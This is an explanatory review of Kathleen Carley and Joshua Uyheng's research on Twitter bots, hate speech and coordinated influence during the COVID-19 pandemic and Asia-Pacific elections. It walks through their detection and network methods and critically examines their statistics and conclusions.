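# Kathleen Carley's research on bots, online hate speech and extremism

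## How do Carley and her colleagues measure bots and hate speech?

Kathleen M. Carley is a computational social scientist at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. She studies how information moves through groups of people and how others can manipulate it, and much of her recent work deals with Twitter. Her curriculum vitae (Carley, 2025) lists degrees in political science and economics from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a doctorate in sociology from Harvard. She directs two research centres at Carnegie Mellon. CASOS, the Center for Computational Analysis of Social and Organizational Systems, develops computer methods for studying groups and networks. IDeaS, the Center for Informed Democracy & Social-cybersecurity, studies disinformation, hate speech and extremism online.

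Her main co-author on hate speech is Joshua Uyheng, who holds an adjunct post at both centres, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Related Faculty*. Two of their papers set out most of the method. In *Bots and online hate during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Uyheng and Carley (2020) asked whether automated accounts and hate speech occur together in the United States and the Philippines. In *Characterizing network dynamics of online hate communities around the COVID-19 pandemic*, Uyheng and Carley (2021) used the same tweets to follow hateful groups over time.

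The Knight Foundation, an American philanthropy, and the Office of Naval Research, which funds science for the US Navy, paid for part of this work. One of the Navy grants is named "Bot Hunter", according to the acknowledgements in *A BOTer World* (Ng and Carley, 2023). Carley's company has also built software for the Navy that looks for hostile influence campaigns, according to Navy SBIR, the Navy's programme for small businesses. These ties help explain why papers about tweets refer so often to manoeuvres and adversaries, but they don't count against the measurements.

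### Social cybersecurity, bots and trolls

Carley calls her field social cybersecurity. It deals with the people who use machines and databases, while ordinary cybersecurity protects the machines and databases themselves. Carley (2020), in *Social cybersecurity*, also distinguishes it from "cognitive security", the study of how a message exploits weaknesses in an individual's mind. She studies people as members of groups, so she looks at both what they talk about and who talks to whom.

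Uyheng and Carley use "bot" in the broadest sense, for any account that relies on at least some automation to pursue an informational aim. This includes "cyborgs", accounts that a person runs with help from software. It also includes many harmless accounts, since people use bots to spread good information as well as bad, as Ng and Carley (2025) stress in *The dual personas of social media bots*. A troll, by contrast, is a person who sets out to disrupt a conversation, often with hate speech. Carley also uses the word for companies and governments that post behind a fake persona.

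Coordination is also distinct from automation, because it describes a relation between accounts. People can coordinate without using bots, as when ten activists agree to post the same hashtag at noon, and a bot can act alone, like a program that tweets the weather. A high bot score is therefore evidence that an account is automated, but it doesn't show who runs the account or why.

### From hashtag to bot score

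In an invented tweet from April 2020, an account in Manila replies to a newspaper, calls the country's senators idiots and adds the hashtag #COVID19PH.

Uyheng and Carley collected tweets by hashtag over 75 days, from 5 March to 19 May 2020, using #COVID19PH for the Philippines and #COVID19US for the United States. This gave them 15 million tweets from 1 million accounts for the Philippines and 12 million from 1.6 million accounts for the United States. They left out #Wuhanvirus, #Chinavirus and #coronavirus because none of them is specific to one country. Using only national hashtags makes the two sets easier to compare, but it leaves out some of the hashtags where hostility towards Chinese people was most likely to appear, as well as Americans who wrote about their own state and never used the national tag.

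Next, BotHunter, a program David Beskow developed with Carley, gives the account a bot score. BotHunter is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of simple tests to the data, such as whether the account is less than a month old, and then classifies the account as a bot or not. The score is roughly the share of trees that classify it as a bot. The trees' tests are learned from accounts with known labels. These include accounts from a bot attack on NATO, accounts of the Internet Research Agency (the Russian organisation that interfered in the 2016 US election) and a large set that Twitter had suspended.

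Some of those examples are not clear cases of automation. The Internet Research Agency employed people to post under false names, which makes many of its accounts trolls in Carley's sense. Twitter also suspended accounts for violent or racist posts, whether or not a program wrote them. A random forest trained on such accounts may detect signs of misbehaviour as well as automation, which complicates a study of whether bots are hateful.

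Labelled bots are scarce, and Beskow and Carley (2018), in *Its All in a Name*, describe a way to collect more. They had noticed that many accounts in the NATO attack used random strings of 15 characters as names. They trained a model to recognise such strings, ran it over 433 million tweets and found 1.7 million accounts, which they intended as training data for later detectors. These accounts were new and had tweeted little, with a median of 54 tweets compared with 8,216 for the average Twitter account. Beskow and Carley warn that any method of collecting bots biases the detector towards the kind of bots that method catches.

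BotHunter has four versions, called tiers, that need different amounts of data. The last column below gives the times Beskow and Carley reported, scaled up to a million accounts, which is about the size of the Philippine dataset.

| Tier | Data for each account | Time for 250 accounts | Time for a million accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Text of one tweet, or the user name | No figure | No figure |
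| 1 | Profile and one tweet | About 1.9 seconds | About 2 hours |
| 2 | Profile and up to 3,200 past tweets | About 3.7 minutes | About 10 days |
| 3 | Tier 2 data plus the timelines of the account's friends | About 20 hours | About 9 years |

Most of the delay comes from Twitter's limits on how fast anyone could download data. A researcher with millions of accounts to study uses a lower tier or draws a sample.

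The Manila account would count as a bot with a score of 0.83, because Uyheng and Carley set the cut-off at 0.8, which they describe as standard. They assume that every account below it is human, even one at 0.79. Beskow and Carley (2020), in *Social Cybersecurity Chapter 13*, recommend a more careful routine, which is to label 200 randomly chosen accounts from the new dataset by hand and then pick a cut-off that suits the task. A high cut-off makes sense where calling a person a bot would be a serious mistake, and a lower one where missing bots would be. They chose 0.5 with Tier 1 for their own COVID-19 data, and such choices considerably change the number of "bots" found. They also suggest describing accounts above the cut-off more modestly, as actors with "bot-like characteristics". Some of the later analyses avoid choosing a cut-off by averaging the raw scores.

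### From words to a hate score

A separate program, Netmapper, counts the words in the tweet by type. It has lists of pronouns, abusive words, absolutist words and identity terms in English and other languages, including Tagalog and Cebuano. The identity terms fall into four classes: political ("senator", "president"), racial or national ("Black", "Filipino"), gender ("women", "transgender") and religious ("priest", "imam"). A term can belong to more than one class.

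In the invented tweet, Netmapper would count one abusive word and one political identity term. Uyheng and Carley also multiply the counts in pairs, so the product of abuse and identity is 1 × 1 = 1. For a tweet that curses the lockdown and mentions nobody, it is 1 × 0 = 0. The products give the classifier a measure of whether two kinds of words occur together, which matters because the team defines hate speech as abuse that targets a group.

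A second random forest turns these numbers into probabilities. It was trained on a widely used set of tweets that Davidson and colleagues published in 2017, labelled as hate speech, offensive speech or ordinary speech. Uyheng and Carley wanted the offensive label so that swearing would not be classed as hate speech, though they accept that it may lead them to miss some real hate speech. The forest did better than a simple rule that labels abuse plus an identity term as hate speech, abuse alone as offensive and everything else as ordinary. They preferred it to a neural network, which might have done better still, because they wanted to see which features of language a prediction was based on.

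This method has at least two weaknesses. The labelled tweets are in English, so applying the classifier to Tagalog assumes that abusive words, pronouns and the other features combine in much the same way there. Netmapper also counts words without identifying who is insulting whom, so a tweet that defends Filipinos against an abusive senator can contain the same kinds of words as one that attacks them. The "targets" of hate reported in the papers are the kinds of identity terms that appear more often where hate scores are high.

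An account's hate score is the average over its tweets in the period, so an account with tweets at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 gets 0.3. A cluster's hate score is the average over its accounts. Each account carries the same weight, whether it posted once or five hundred times, so a cluster can have a low score even if one very busy account posts all the hateful tweets.

### From replies to clusters

ORA, the group's network software, builds a network for each day in which accounts are points and the interactions between them are links. Retweets, replies, mentions and quotes all strengthen a link equally, so the Manila account's reply ties it to the newspaper as strongly as a friendly retweet would have.

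The Leiden algorithm then divides the network into clusters. It moves accounts between groups and keeps the changes that raise the number of links inside groups above what chance would produce. The researcher does not have to fix the number of clusters beforehand. An angry crowd and the person it is attacking can easily end up in one cluster, so a cluster is not necessarily a like-minded community. Uyheng and Carley note that several hateful accounts may share a cluster because they are harassing the same victim, without ever addressing one another.

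An invented cluster of five accounts shows how the measures work. Account A is linked to B, C, D and E. B is also linked to C, and D is linked to E. For simplicity, the example ignores the direction of these six links.

Density is the share of possible links that exist. Five accounts can form 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs, so six links give a density of 6 / 10 = 0.6. Large clusters almost always have a lower density because their members don't talk to everyone else in the cluster. With the same average number of links per account, a cluster of 50 accounts would have 60 of 1,225 possible links, and its density would be about 0.05.

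The E/I index compares a group's external links (E) with its internal ones (I), using the formula (E − I) / (E + I). If the five accounts have six links among themselves and two to outsiders, the index is (2 − 6) / (2 + 6) = −0.5, which indicates a fairly closed group. With 18 outside links, the index would be (18 − 6) / (18 + 6) = +0.5 but the density would still be 0.6, so a tightly knit group can also have many links to the rest of Twitter.

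The Cheeger score is harder to interpret. Uyheng and Carley read a high value as a bottleneck, meaning that communication runs through a few accounts, and in the later paper they call such clusters hierarchical. Under the usual definition in graph theory, however, a high value means that the cluster is hard to split. The score is the lowest result one can get by splitting the cluster in two and dividing the number of links between the parts by the number of accounts in the smaller part. In the invented cluster, cutting off B and C breaks two links for two accounts, which gives 1. If all five accounts had links to one another, A would lose its special position, but the score would rise to 3. Unless ORA computes the score differently, the word "hierarchical" calls for some caution.

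For individual accounts, ORA calculates four kinds of centrality, each a different idea of influence:

- Total degree centrality is the amount of interaction an account has with others.
- Betweenness centrality is high for accounts that lie on the shortest routes between other accounts, and so act as bridges.
- Closeness centrality is high for accounts that can reach everyone else in few steps.
- Eigenvector centrality is high for accounts whose contacts are themselves well connected.

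All four describe a position in the network. Whether anybody changed their mind because of a tweet is beyond what they can measure.

### BEND, a vocabulary for influence

Carley's group interprets such patterns using BEND, a list of 16 manoeuvres. It grew out of an older list for Russian propaganda, the "four Ds" (distract, distort, dismay and disrupt). Carley found that list too narrow because campaigns also flatter and encourage people, and change who is in contact with whom. BEND therefore has eight manoeuvres that work on the narrative and eight that work on the network. Half of each group are called positive and half negative, though "positive" is not a moral judgement. The narrative manoeuvres are engage, explain, excite and enhance (positive) and dismiss, distort, dismay and distract (negative). The network manoeuvres are back, build, bridge and boost (positive) and neutralize, nuke,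 narrow and neglect (negative).

Carley gives an example from Ukraine that contains both types of manoeuvre. Some young men who didn't know one another were posting provocative pictures of women. Bots began to mention several of the men in the same tweets, and the men started to follow each other and formed a group. This is "build", a network manoeuvre. Later the bots slipped in messages about where to find weapons and how to join the fighting. She classes that as "distort", a narrative manoeuvre, because it changed what the group was talking about.

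Calling bot activity a campaign requires some idea of what the people behind the bots wanted, and the measurements are much less helpful for working that out. In Knight Foundation's *Social influence campaign in the cyber information environment* (2020), Carley wrote that researchers were only "beginning to be able to identify intent" with BEND, and that no tool could automatically recognise messages aimed at minorities. The COVID-19 studies use BEND to interpret their measurements. For instance, if bots have many well-connected contacts, Uyheng and Carley suggest that they may be swarming around influential accounts to amplify a message. The data would also fit bots that simply retweet whatever is popular.

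### Finding accounts that act together

BotHunter scores each account separately, so it can miss a group of ordinary-looking accounts that work together. In *A Synchronized Action Framework for Responsible Detection of Coordination on Social Media*, Magelinski, Ng and Carley (2021) look for such groups by linking accounts that do the same thing within five minutes of each other, such as using the same hashtag, sharing the same web address or mentioning the same user.

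The five-minute window slides along the timeline. With fixed blocks, posts at 12:04 and 12:06 could fall on either side of a boundary, and a researcher could lose up to half of all links. The method also keeps spammers from inflating the strength of links. If one account uses a hashtag twice in the window and another uses it a hundred times, the link between them has a strength of about two. The three kinds of action form three layers of one network, and a clustering algorithm searches them together. A stricter version requires a match on two things at once, such as the same hashtag and the same mention in a single tweet.

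Magelinski and colleagues tested this method on 9.9 million tweets from about 3.6 million accounts, collected between April and June 2020 with search terms such as "reopen" and "liberate" to study the Reopen America protests against COVID-19 restrictions. The first groups they found had little to do with the protests: the local accounts of 7News, an Australian broadcaster; a Mexican campaign against single-use plastic, whose slogan included the word "libérate"; and Indian tax inspectors who wanted the government to "reopen" a transfer scheme. All three were openly coordinated, which is good evidence that the method works on easy cases.

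The picture for the protests was less clear. The most central account in the densest cluster was FedUpUSA, which presents itself as an alternative news source. Magelinski and colleagues examined this account and two of its strongest contacts. The three pushed the same hashtags at nearly the same times, but one concentrated on Michigan, another on Minnesota and the third on North Carolina. They never shared the same web address. They also wrote their own material and had real conversations with other users, so the team infers that a bot detector would not have flagged them.

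That finding is hard to reconcile with the team's ethical argument. Police forces already use social media to disrupt protests, and Magelinski and colleagues worry that a tool for detecting coordination would give police more power over legitimate organisers. They therefore look only for synchronised action, which they argue people can hardly manage without automation. Yet the three accounts in their most interesting case behaved much like people. The team also acknowledges that busy hashtags link strangers by accident, sometimes even those with opposite views, and does not claim that the three accounts worked together behind the scenes.

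## Did bots spread hate during the COVID-19 pandemic?

In the simplest test in their 2020 study, Uyheng and Carley found that accounts with higher bot scores were no more hateful than other accounts in either the United States or the Philippines. Yet they write in the abstract that "bot activity is linked to higher hate in both countries". That claim comes from a separate analysis, which compares clusters instead of accounts.

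Bots made up 14.9% of the American accounts and 15.7% of the Philippine ones at the 0.8 cut-off. The average American bot posted about 13 tweets in the 75 days, compared with 6 for other American accounts. In the Philippines, bots averaged 23 tweets and other accounts 15. Hate was rare in both countries. The average tweet had a hate score of 0.10 in the United States and 0.09 in the Philippines, while average scores for offensive speech were close to 0.28 and 0.27.

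The correlation between an account's bot score and its hate score was −0.016 in the United States and −0.024 in the Philippines. For single tweets, it was −0.037 in the United States and −0.003 in the Philippines. Correlations range from −1 to +1, and even the strongest of these four accounts for only about 0.1% of the variation in hate scores. All four are statistically significant, as almost any correlation would be with millions of tweets.

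Uyheng and Carley also asked whether hateful bots were influential. They called an account "high-hate" if its hate score was in the top quarter. That is a low bar, since the average American account scored 0.107 with a standard deviation of 0.066, which means the top quarter must begin at 0.22 or below. Among high-hate accounts in the United States, people interacted with others far more than bots did, and Uyheng and Carley conclude that the most active spreaders of hate there were human. In the Philippines, people had more interactions than bots at every level of hate. Bots had better-connected contacts in both countries. Uyheng and Carley also compared closeness centrality, which they treat as a measure of control over the flow of information. In the United States, high-hate bots and low-hate people scored highest on it, and in the Philippines, bots scored slightly higher than people with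 similar levels of hate. This appears to be the basis for the statement that hateful bots "control major aspects of information flow", though a central position doesn't show that anyone listened to them.

The two countries differed more in whom the hateful accounts talked about. High-hate accounts in the United States used more than 0.4 racial or national terms per tweet. In the Philippines, political terms were the most common, at 0.2 to 0.3 per tweet, and racial ones were scarce. Bots and people in the same country mostly talked about the same kinds of target, though hateful American bots used more political terms and fewer racial ones than hateful American people did. Hateful accounts used more identity terms of every kind, but this is partly because the classifier uses identity terms to recognise hate.

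### When do bots go with more hate?

For the cluster analysis, Uyheng and Carley calculated an average bot score and an average hate score for each cluster on each day. There were about 900 clusters a day in the United States and 350 in the Philippines, or roughly 67,000 and 26,000 over the whole period. In their basic regression, which treats the relationship between bot and hate scores as the same in every cluster, the coefficient for bots was −0.016 in the United States and −0.017 in the Philippines, so clusters with more bot-like accounts were slightly less hateful.

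The final model lets the role of bots depend on the shape of the cluster. For the United States, the change in hate score for each unit of bot score is:

−0.103 + 0.065 × density − 0.074 × E/I index

The table applies this formula to five kinds of cluster, including the invented group of five accounts from the previous section.

| Cluster | Density | E/I index | Slope of hate on bot score |
|---|---|---|---|
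| Everyone linked to everyone, no outside contact | 1 | −1 | +0.036 |
| Half of all links present, no outside contact | 0.5 | −1 | +0.004 |
| The invented five accounts | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.027 |
| Fifty loosely linked accounts, no outside contact | 0.05 | −1 | −0.026 |
| Everyone linked to everyone, as many links outside as inside | 1 | 0 | −0.038 |

In a fully isolated cluster, bots are associated with more hate only above a density of about 0.45. At an E/I index of 0, they are not associated with more hate at any density. A group of four accounts can easily reach a density of 0.5, because if three of them retweet one post by the fourth, that makes three of the six possible links. Fifty accounts would need more than 550 links in a single day to pass 0.45, or about 22 for each account. The clusters where bots are associated with more hate are therefore probably tiny, and Uyheng and Carley don't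 report how many there were.

The effect is also small where it is positive. In the first cluster of the table, increasing the average bot score from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the predicted hate score from about 0.10 to 0.12. In a sparse cluster with an E/I index of 0, the same increase lowers the predicted score from about 0.12 to 0.06.

For the Philippines, the slope is −0.051 + 0.166 × density − 0.058 × Cheeger score. The last term is not statistically significant. Without it, the slope is positive above a density of about 0.31, but including it with a Cheeger score of 0.5 raises that threshold to 0.48. The paper gives the bot coefficient as −0.051 in the table but −0.041 in the text. Using −0.041 without the Cheeger term would lower the threshold to about 0.25. The table is more likely to be right, because it also lists −0.041 as the coefficient for the E/I index in the basic model.

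Uyheng and Carley take the interaction to mean that "bots spread hate most effectively in tightly connected groups". The interaction with density holds in both countries and is the paper's best evidence that bots and hate are related. But according to the abstract, the link exists in general and is stronger in "denser and more isolated" communities, whereas in the regression it is generally negative and becomes positive only in such communities. Isolation also changes the role of bots only in the American data, as model selection dropped the interaction between bots and isolation for the Philippines. Nor do the coefficients establish that bots spread hate, since they would be the same if bots had joined groups that were already hateful.

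### What hateful groups looked like

In their 2021 study of the same tweets, Uyheng and Carley left bots out and followed the clusters from day to day. Average hate hardly changed, with a modest rise in the United States. But a measure they call "hate community homogeneity" rose quickly during March in both countries and then slowly fell. They interpret this as hateful users first gathering in the same groups and later dispersing.

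The measure is the logarithm of the ratio of a cluster's average hate score to the variance of its members' scores. It can be high for a harmless cluster if the members' scores are similar. A cluster with an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.01 has a ratio of 0.1 / 0.0001 = 1,000, while a more hateful cluster with an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2 has a ratio of only 10. Since average hate stayed flat in March, the rise must have come mostly from members' scores becoming more alike. This could happen if many people retweeted the same posts, because they would all receive the same score. A more conventional measure, which checks whether accounts with similar hate scores interact directly, did not rise at the same time. In the United States, the two measures were negatively correlated (−0.33).

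The study's main structural finding is that hate was higher in clusters that were smaller, more isolated and more "hierarchical", as the authors interpret the Cheeger score. Hate was also higher in less dense clusters, a result they leave out of the abstract. This is compatible with the 2020 study's emphasis on density, although the two results appear to conflict. By the 2020 coefficients, denser clusters have more hate only where the average bot score is above about 0.69 in the United States or 0.55 in the Philippines. Most clusters would fall below those thresholds, so a model without bots finds less hate in denser clusters.

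Other researchers disagree about how isolated hateful users were. He, Ziems and colleagues (2020), in *Racism is a Virus*, studied anti-Asian hate in 206 million English tweets and found that hateful users and those who opposed them interacted extensively. But *A Virus Has No Religion* (2021), a study of Islamophobia among 12,328 users, describes an "echo-chamber effect" in which the most hateful users closely followed each other. Evkoski, Pelicon and colleagues (2021), in *Retweet communities reveal the main sources of hate speech*, traced about 60% of unacceptable Slovenian tweets to one moderately sized right-wing community. Their network used only retweets, which usually signal agreement, whereas Uyheng and Carley's isolated clusters may also contain arguments between users.

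### How fast did hate spread?

Uyheng and Carley also estimated a reproduction number for hate speech. In epidemiology this is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. They used a formula from Fisman, Hauck and colleagues (2013), in *An IDEA for Short Term Outbreak Projection*:

I = (R₀ / (1 + d)^t)^t

Here R₀ is the reproduction number, t is time and d is a factor that slows the growth. For a disease, t is measured in generations of infections, and I is the number of new cases in each generation. In *The COVID-19 social media infodemic* (2020), Cinelli, Quattrociocchi and colleagues adapted the formula to count the people who had posted about COVID-19 by a given day, and estimated R₀ on Twitter at 1.65 to 2.06. Uyheng and Carley instead used the cumulative number of hateful tweets, and tried three definitions of "hateful".

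| Tweets counted as hateful | R₀, United States | R₀, Philippines |
|---|---|---|
| The half with the highest hate scores | 2.11 | 2.16 |
| The quarter with the highest hate scores | 2.04 | 2.11 |
| Hate score of at least 0.5 | 1.44 | 1.51 |

They conclude that hate spread about as fast as other information about COVID-19. The top row can't support this, because it counts half of all tweets as hateful by definition and so mainly tracks the growth of the whole conversation. The average hate score in these data was about 0.1, so most of the tweets counted as hateful in that row were almost certainly not hate speech. Only the bottom row is limited to tweets that the classifier gave at least a 50% chance of being hateful, and both of its values are below the range that Cinelli and colleagues found.

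The numbers are also hard to interpret as contagion. They would mean that each tweet counted as hateful on the strictest definition led to between one and two others only if one "generation" of hate lasted exactly a day. If it lasted two days, the American figure of 1.44 would become 1.44², or about 2.1. The formula also describes new cases, which rise and then fall, whereas a cumulative count can never fall. Yet with the published values of R₀ and d, all six fitted curves start to decline around day 50 of the 75. Cinelli and colleagues class the formula among models that reproduce data without explaining how the growth happens.

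### From "Chinese" to "President"

The two studies described so far end in May 2020. Uyheng, Bellutta and Carley compared March with August 2020 in *From Xenophobia to Political Confrontation*, a conference paper from that year. They started with more than 200 million tweets about the pandemic and kept those with words such as "racist", "bigot" or "xenophobic" in dozens of languages, which left 518,000 for March and 176,000 for August. When one of these tweets was a reply, they also collected the tweet it answered, which they expected to be racist.

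Hate was again rare. The most hateful set was the August tweets that mentioned racism, and only 1.56% of those had a hate score above 0.5. Tweets in this set were more hateful than the ones they replied to, the opposite of what the team had expected. Uyheng and colleagues infer that people had begun to use "racist" as an insult.

They then counted identity terms. The table gives each term's frequency as a percentage of the most common identity term in the same set.

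| Term | Mentions racism, March | Mentions racism, August | Was answered, March | Was answered, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 17.4 | 9.4 | 22.4 | 6.4 |
| Chinese | 13.3 | 3.1 | 100 | 8.2 |
| American | 7.2 | 17.0 | 23.2 | 36.2 |
| President | 6.6 | 8.7 | 21.5 | 40.0 |

The change is large, especially in the tweets that people replied to. It also agrees with a study of 13 million tweets, cited in the literature review *Anti-Asian sentiment on social media and mental health*, in which anti-Asian keywords peaked in March 2020 and then declined. But Uyheng and colleagues' percentages appear to cover all the collected tweets, not just the hateful ones, so they describe the discussion of racism in general. In the abstract, the researchers present them as describing "hateful racism discourse", which is a much smaller body of text.

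The conference paper didn't measure bots, but the team did so in a longer article in *Social Media + Society*. *How Bots Manipulated Online Hate in the Pandemic* (Uyheng and Bellutta, 2022) summarises that article. It reports that people wrote most of the hate against Asians in March, and that by August more of the hate targeted American political figures and came from bots. Bots used "Chinese" and "Asian" less than people did, and "American" and "President" more.

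Uyheng and Bellutta's most interesting result is that more bot activity at one time predicted more hate later, although the two were not significantly correlated at the same time. They suggest that bots that are not especially hateful themselves may provoke hate in others, for example by sharing controversial material or bringing hostile groups into contact. This would explain why the 2020 study found no correlation between the bot and hate scores of individual accounts. They don't state in the summary how long the delay was or how strongly bots predicted hate, so it is hard to judge how much the result matters in practice.

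### Does prediction show cause?

The order of events is evidence for Uyheng and Bellutta's explanation, because a cause comes before its effect, but it also fits other explanations. If a president called COVID-19 "the Chinese virus" at a press conference, automated accounts could repost the headline within seconds, while people argued about it for the rest of the day. Bot activity would then predict hate even if nobody had seen a bot's tweet.

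Outside events affected these conversations. He and colleagues found that after a gunman killed six Asian women in Atlanta in March 2021, tweets opposing anti-Asian hate rose by 401% within a week and hateful tweets rose by 18%. The racism study covered March to August 2020, when the Black Lives Matter protests began and the presidential campaign intensified. Either could have brought both more political bots and more political anger.

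Tracking individual users over time would give better evidence. If bots provoke hate, people who interacted with bots should become more hateful afterwards than similar people who didn't, and hate should fall when Twitter removes the bots. He and colleagues did something close to the first test, though with hateful content instead of bots, and found that users were highly likely to become hateful after exposure to it. But people who were already inclined towards hate may have chosen to follow hateful accounts. Uyheng and Bellutta write cautiously that bots "may" trigger hate, but in the title of their summary they describe bots as "manipulating" it.

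### Is hostility to a president hate speech?

Much of the "hate" in these studies is aimed at politicians. Political terms are the main target in the Philippine data, and "President" is one of the words that gained most in the American racism data. Whether this counts as hate speech depends on the definition. The team's software counts "president" as an identity term, like "Black" or "women", so an insult to a president for mishandling the pandemic can get a high hate score.

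He and colleagues use a narrower definition, which requires hostility towards people for an arbitrary or irrelevant feature and distinguishes hate from strong criticism. For example, they count "China let the pandemic get out of hand" as criticism, but a tweet calling this typical of the Chinese as hate. By that standard, abusing a president for his decisions is not hate speech, however crude the language, but abusing him for his ethnicity is. Evkoski and colleagues avoid part of the problem by grouping insults, obscenities and threats together as "unacceptable" speech. In Slovenia, most of this speech was political or ideological.

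In 2021, Uyheng and Carley wrote that Philippine hate "strikes up" at leaders whom people considered ineffective, instead of down at a minority. The conference paper likewise describes the August tweets as criticism of President Trump. Some of the anger had an anti-racist motive. *Exploring U.S. Shifts in Anti-Asian Sentiment with the Emergence of COVID-19* reports that Twitter users were already criticising Trump in March for saying "Chinese virus". A person who swore at him for that phrase could be put in the same category as a person who swore at Chinese people.

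The distinction changes what the findings about bots mean. Bots that turn people against an ethnic minority and bots that stir up anger at a president before an election may both be manipulation, but they do different harm and call for different responses. Uyheng and Carley argue that policy should distinguish racial from political hate, but a single hate score can't separate the two, and neither can a regression that uses that score as the outcome. The positive slopes for dense clusters in the Philippines, where politicians were the main target, may largely reflect bots among people who were angry with their government.

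## Does the pattern hold in elections and extremist networks?

During the pandemic, bots were associated with more hate only in small, tightly knit groups. To study bots around elections, Uyheng and Carley (2021), in *Computational Analysis of Bot Activity in the Asia-Pacific*, compared Twitter conversations about national votes in Indonesia and the Philippines in 2019 and in Taiwan and Singapore in 2020. In a smaller project that used the same approach, *Characterizing Bot Networks on Twitter* (2019), Uyheng, Carley and colleagues had found that the number and influence of bots varied across the Philippine and Indonesian elections and a dispute over a military base in Okinawa.

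The researchers collected five weeks of tweets for each election, ending the week after the vote, using official hashtags such as #Halalan2019 and the names of leading candidates. They ran only Tier 1 of BotHunter because higher tiers also use an account's network to identify bots, so it would have been circular to then find that accounts labeled as bots had unusual networks.

| | Indonesia | Philippines | Singapore | Taiwan |
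|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 866,000 | 779,000 | 240,000 | 274,000 |
| Accounts | 204,000 | 227,000 | 42,000 | 86,000 |
| Tweets per account, bot score above 0.9 compared with below 0.1 | 4 times as many | Twice as many | Twice as many | About 1.5 times as many |
| Most bots in dense, isolated clusters? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who used more abusive words? | Bots | No difference | No difference | People |

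The cluster result resembles the pandemic finding, but it doesn't involve hate speech. The regression predicts a cluster's average bot score from its density and E/I index. In Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore, the predicted score was high in dense, isolated clusters and in sparse clusters with many outside contacts. Uyheng and Carley describe both groups in the text but mention only the dense, isolated one in the abstract. In Taiwan, denser clusters had fewer bots regardless of how isolated they were.

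Very small clusters may account for much of this. Two accounts that reply to each other and to nobody else form a cluster with a density of 1 and an E/I index of −1, the most extreme values possible. A spammer's two accounts would form such a cluster by retweeting each other, and hardly anyone would see the tweets. Uyheng and Carley don't report how large the clusters were.

### Were the election bots abusive?

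The election study's closest measure of hate speech is a count of abusive words, which includes offensive speech whether or not it targets a group. Abusive language was clearly associated with bots only in Indonesia, especially when the tweets were also harder to read. In Taiwan, it was associated with people, especially those who wrote simply. In the Philippines and Singapore, bots and people were about equally abusive.

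Uyheng and Carley summarize their results less carefully than they report them in the text. In the abstract, they list abusive language among the general traits of bots, and their closing table has a "Yes" for more abusive bots in the Philippines and Singapore, although the text reports no difference in those countries. The text is more reliable because it discusses the regression country by country.

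They also conclude that bots reached people through mentions. Their evidence is assortativity, a measure that is positive when bots mostly interact with bots and people with people, and negative when the two mix more than they would by chance. For mentions, it was −0.01 or −0.02 in three countries and slightly positive in the Philippines. Values this close to zero mean an account's bot score had almost no bearing on whom it mentioned, so bots reached people about as much as they would have by mentioning accounts at random.

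Uyheng and Carley compared each hashtag's share of all hashtag use among likely bots, which scored above 0.8, with its share among likely people, who scored below 0.2. A hashtag that made up 2% of the bots' hashtags and 0.5% of the people's, for example, counted as one that bots favoured. Some of these were partisan, such as #BBMTheRealVP, a reference to the claim that the 2016 Philippine vice-presidential election had been stolen. Others promoted Korean pop groups in all four countries and jewellery in Singapore.

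A slogan of QAnon, the American conspiracy theory about a secret struggle led by Donald Trump, also appeared among the hashtags that bots favoured, ranking 25th in the Philippines and 7th in Singapore. Some of the Philippine tweets presented the election as an act of religious consecration, while the Singaporean ones mentioned vaccines and COVID-19. Uyheng and Carley write that they don't want to overstate the effect on the elections. In their conclusion, however, they cite QAnon sympathies as a sign of how serious the problem is in the Philippines and describe Singapore as less badly affected, although the slogan ranked higher there.

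### Philippine hate in an election and a pandemic

Uyheng and Carley studied hate speech again in a 2023 article that compares a national election in the Philippines with the first outbreak of COVID-19. Uyheng's *The Role of Narratives and Networks in the Spread of Online Hate* summarises the article without giving coefficients, so the size of the effects is unclear.

During the election, hateful tweets mixed politics with religion. Each camp accused the other's supporters of moral hypocrisy for siding with corrupt politicians. During the pandemic, the central theme was race. People wrote that the government valued Filipino lives less than those of Chinese foreigners, and they blamed both the Chinese and President Duterte, who was seeking good relations with China.

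This differs from the 2020 study, in which hateful accounts in the Philippines used many political terms and few racial ones. Both findings could be true if people mostly attacked Duterte and his government by name and gave China as the reason. Such tweets would count as political by their identity terms, but a reader looking for the story behind them would notice the racial grievance.

Bots took part mainly in political and religious hate in both periods. People were more likely to express hostility towards the Chinese. If that is right, the most clearly racist part of the Philippine conversation came largely from people, at least as BotHunter defines them.

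The network results fit less well with the earlier studies. Hateful groups had many links to the mainstream in both periods, whereas the team had previously found more hate in isolated clusters. Uyheng suggests that these groups wanted to influence the wider debate. A simpler possibility is that elections and pandemics lead hostile camps to argue under the same hashtags.

Bots also behaved differently in the two periods. During the election, hateful groups with more bots were better organised, which Uyheng takes as a sign that someone may have used bots in a coordinated way. During the pandemic, bots tended to be in less tightly connected groups. That weakens the 2020 claim that bots spread hate most effectively in tightly connected groups, because few of the pandemic bots would have been in them.

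### What does bot detection miss when trolls are paid?

Media researchers Jonathan Corpus Ong and Jason Cabañes spent 12 months interviewing and observing people who produce disinformation in the Philippines, according to the Philippine news site Rappler. These people included operators of fake Facebook and Twitter accounts and the strategists who gave them scripts and schedules. Ong and Cabañes wrote in Rappler that some informants gave them the passwords to fake accounts. Operators had used these accounts to spread divisive memes and revisionist history since the run-up to the 2016 election.

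The report *Architects of Networked Disinformation* describes a hierarchy with advertising and public relations strategists at the top, followed by anonymous influencers with large followings and then the operators of ordinary-looking fake accounts. Many had respectable day jobs in advertising, programming or political offices, according to the University of Leeds' *Fake news production and social media 'trolls'*.

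Ong and Cabañes followed this up in 2019 with a report for a NATO-accredited research centre in Latvia. They identified four ways of organising the work, each with a different mix of political and commercial motives. Ong said in *Philippines' 'fake news' farms thrive due to politicians, industry players* (2019) that the typical Philippine troll is a "savvy entrepreneur" looking for both political and corporate clients.

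Suppose one of these operators runs five accounts by hand and posts scripted insults about a senator. An accurate bot detector should give all five a low score, and Uyheng and Carley would then count them as five ordinary people. When they find that people spread more hate than bots, or that the two are equally abusive, the "people" may include paid workers. A weak correlation between bot scores and hate scores therefore doesn't show that the hate was spontaneous.

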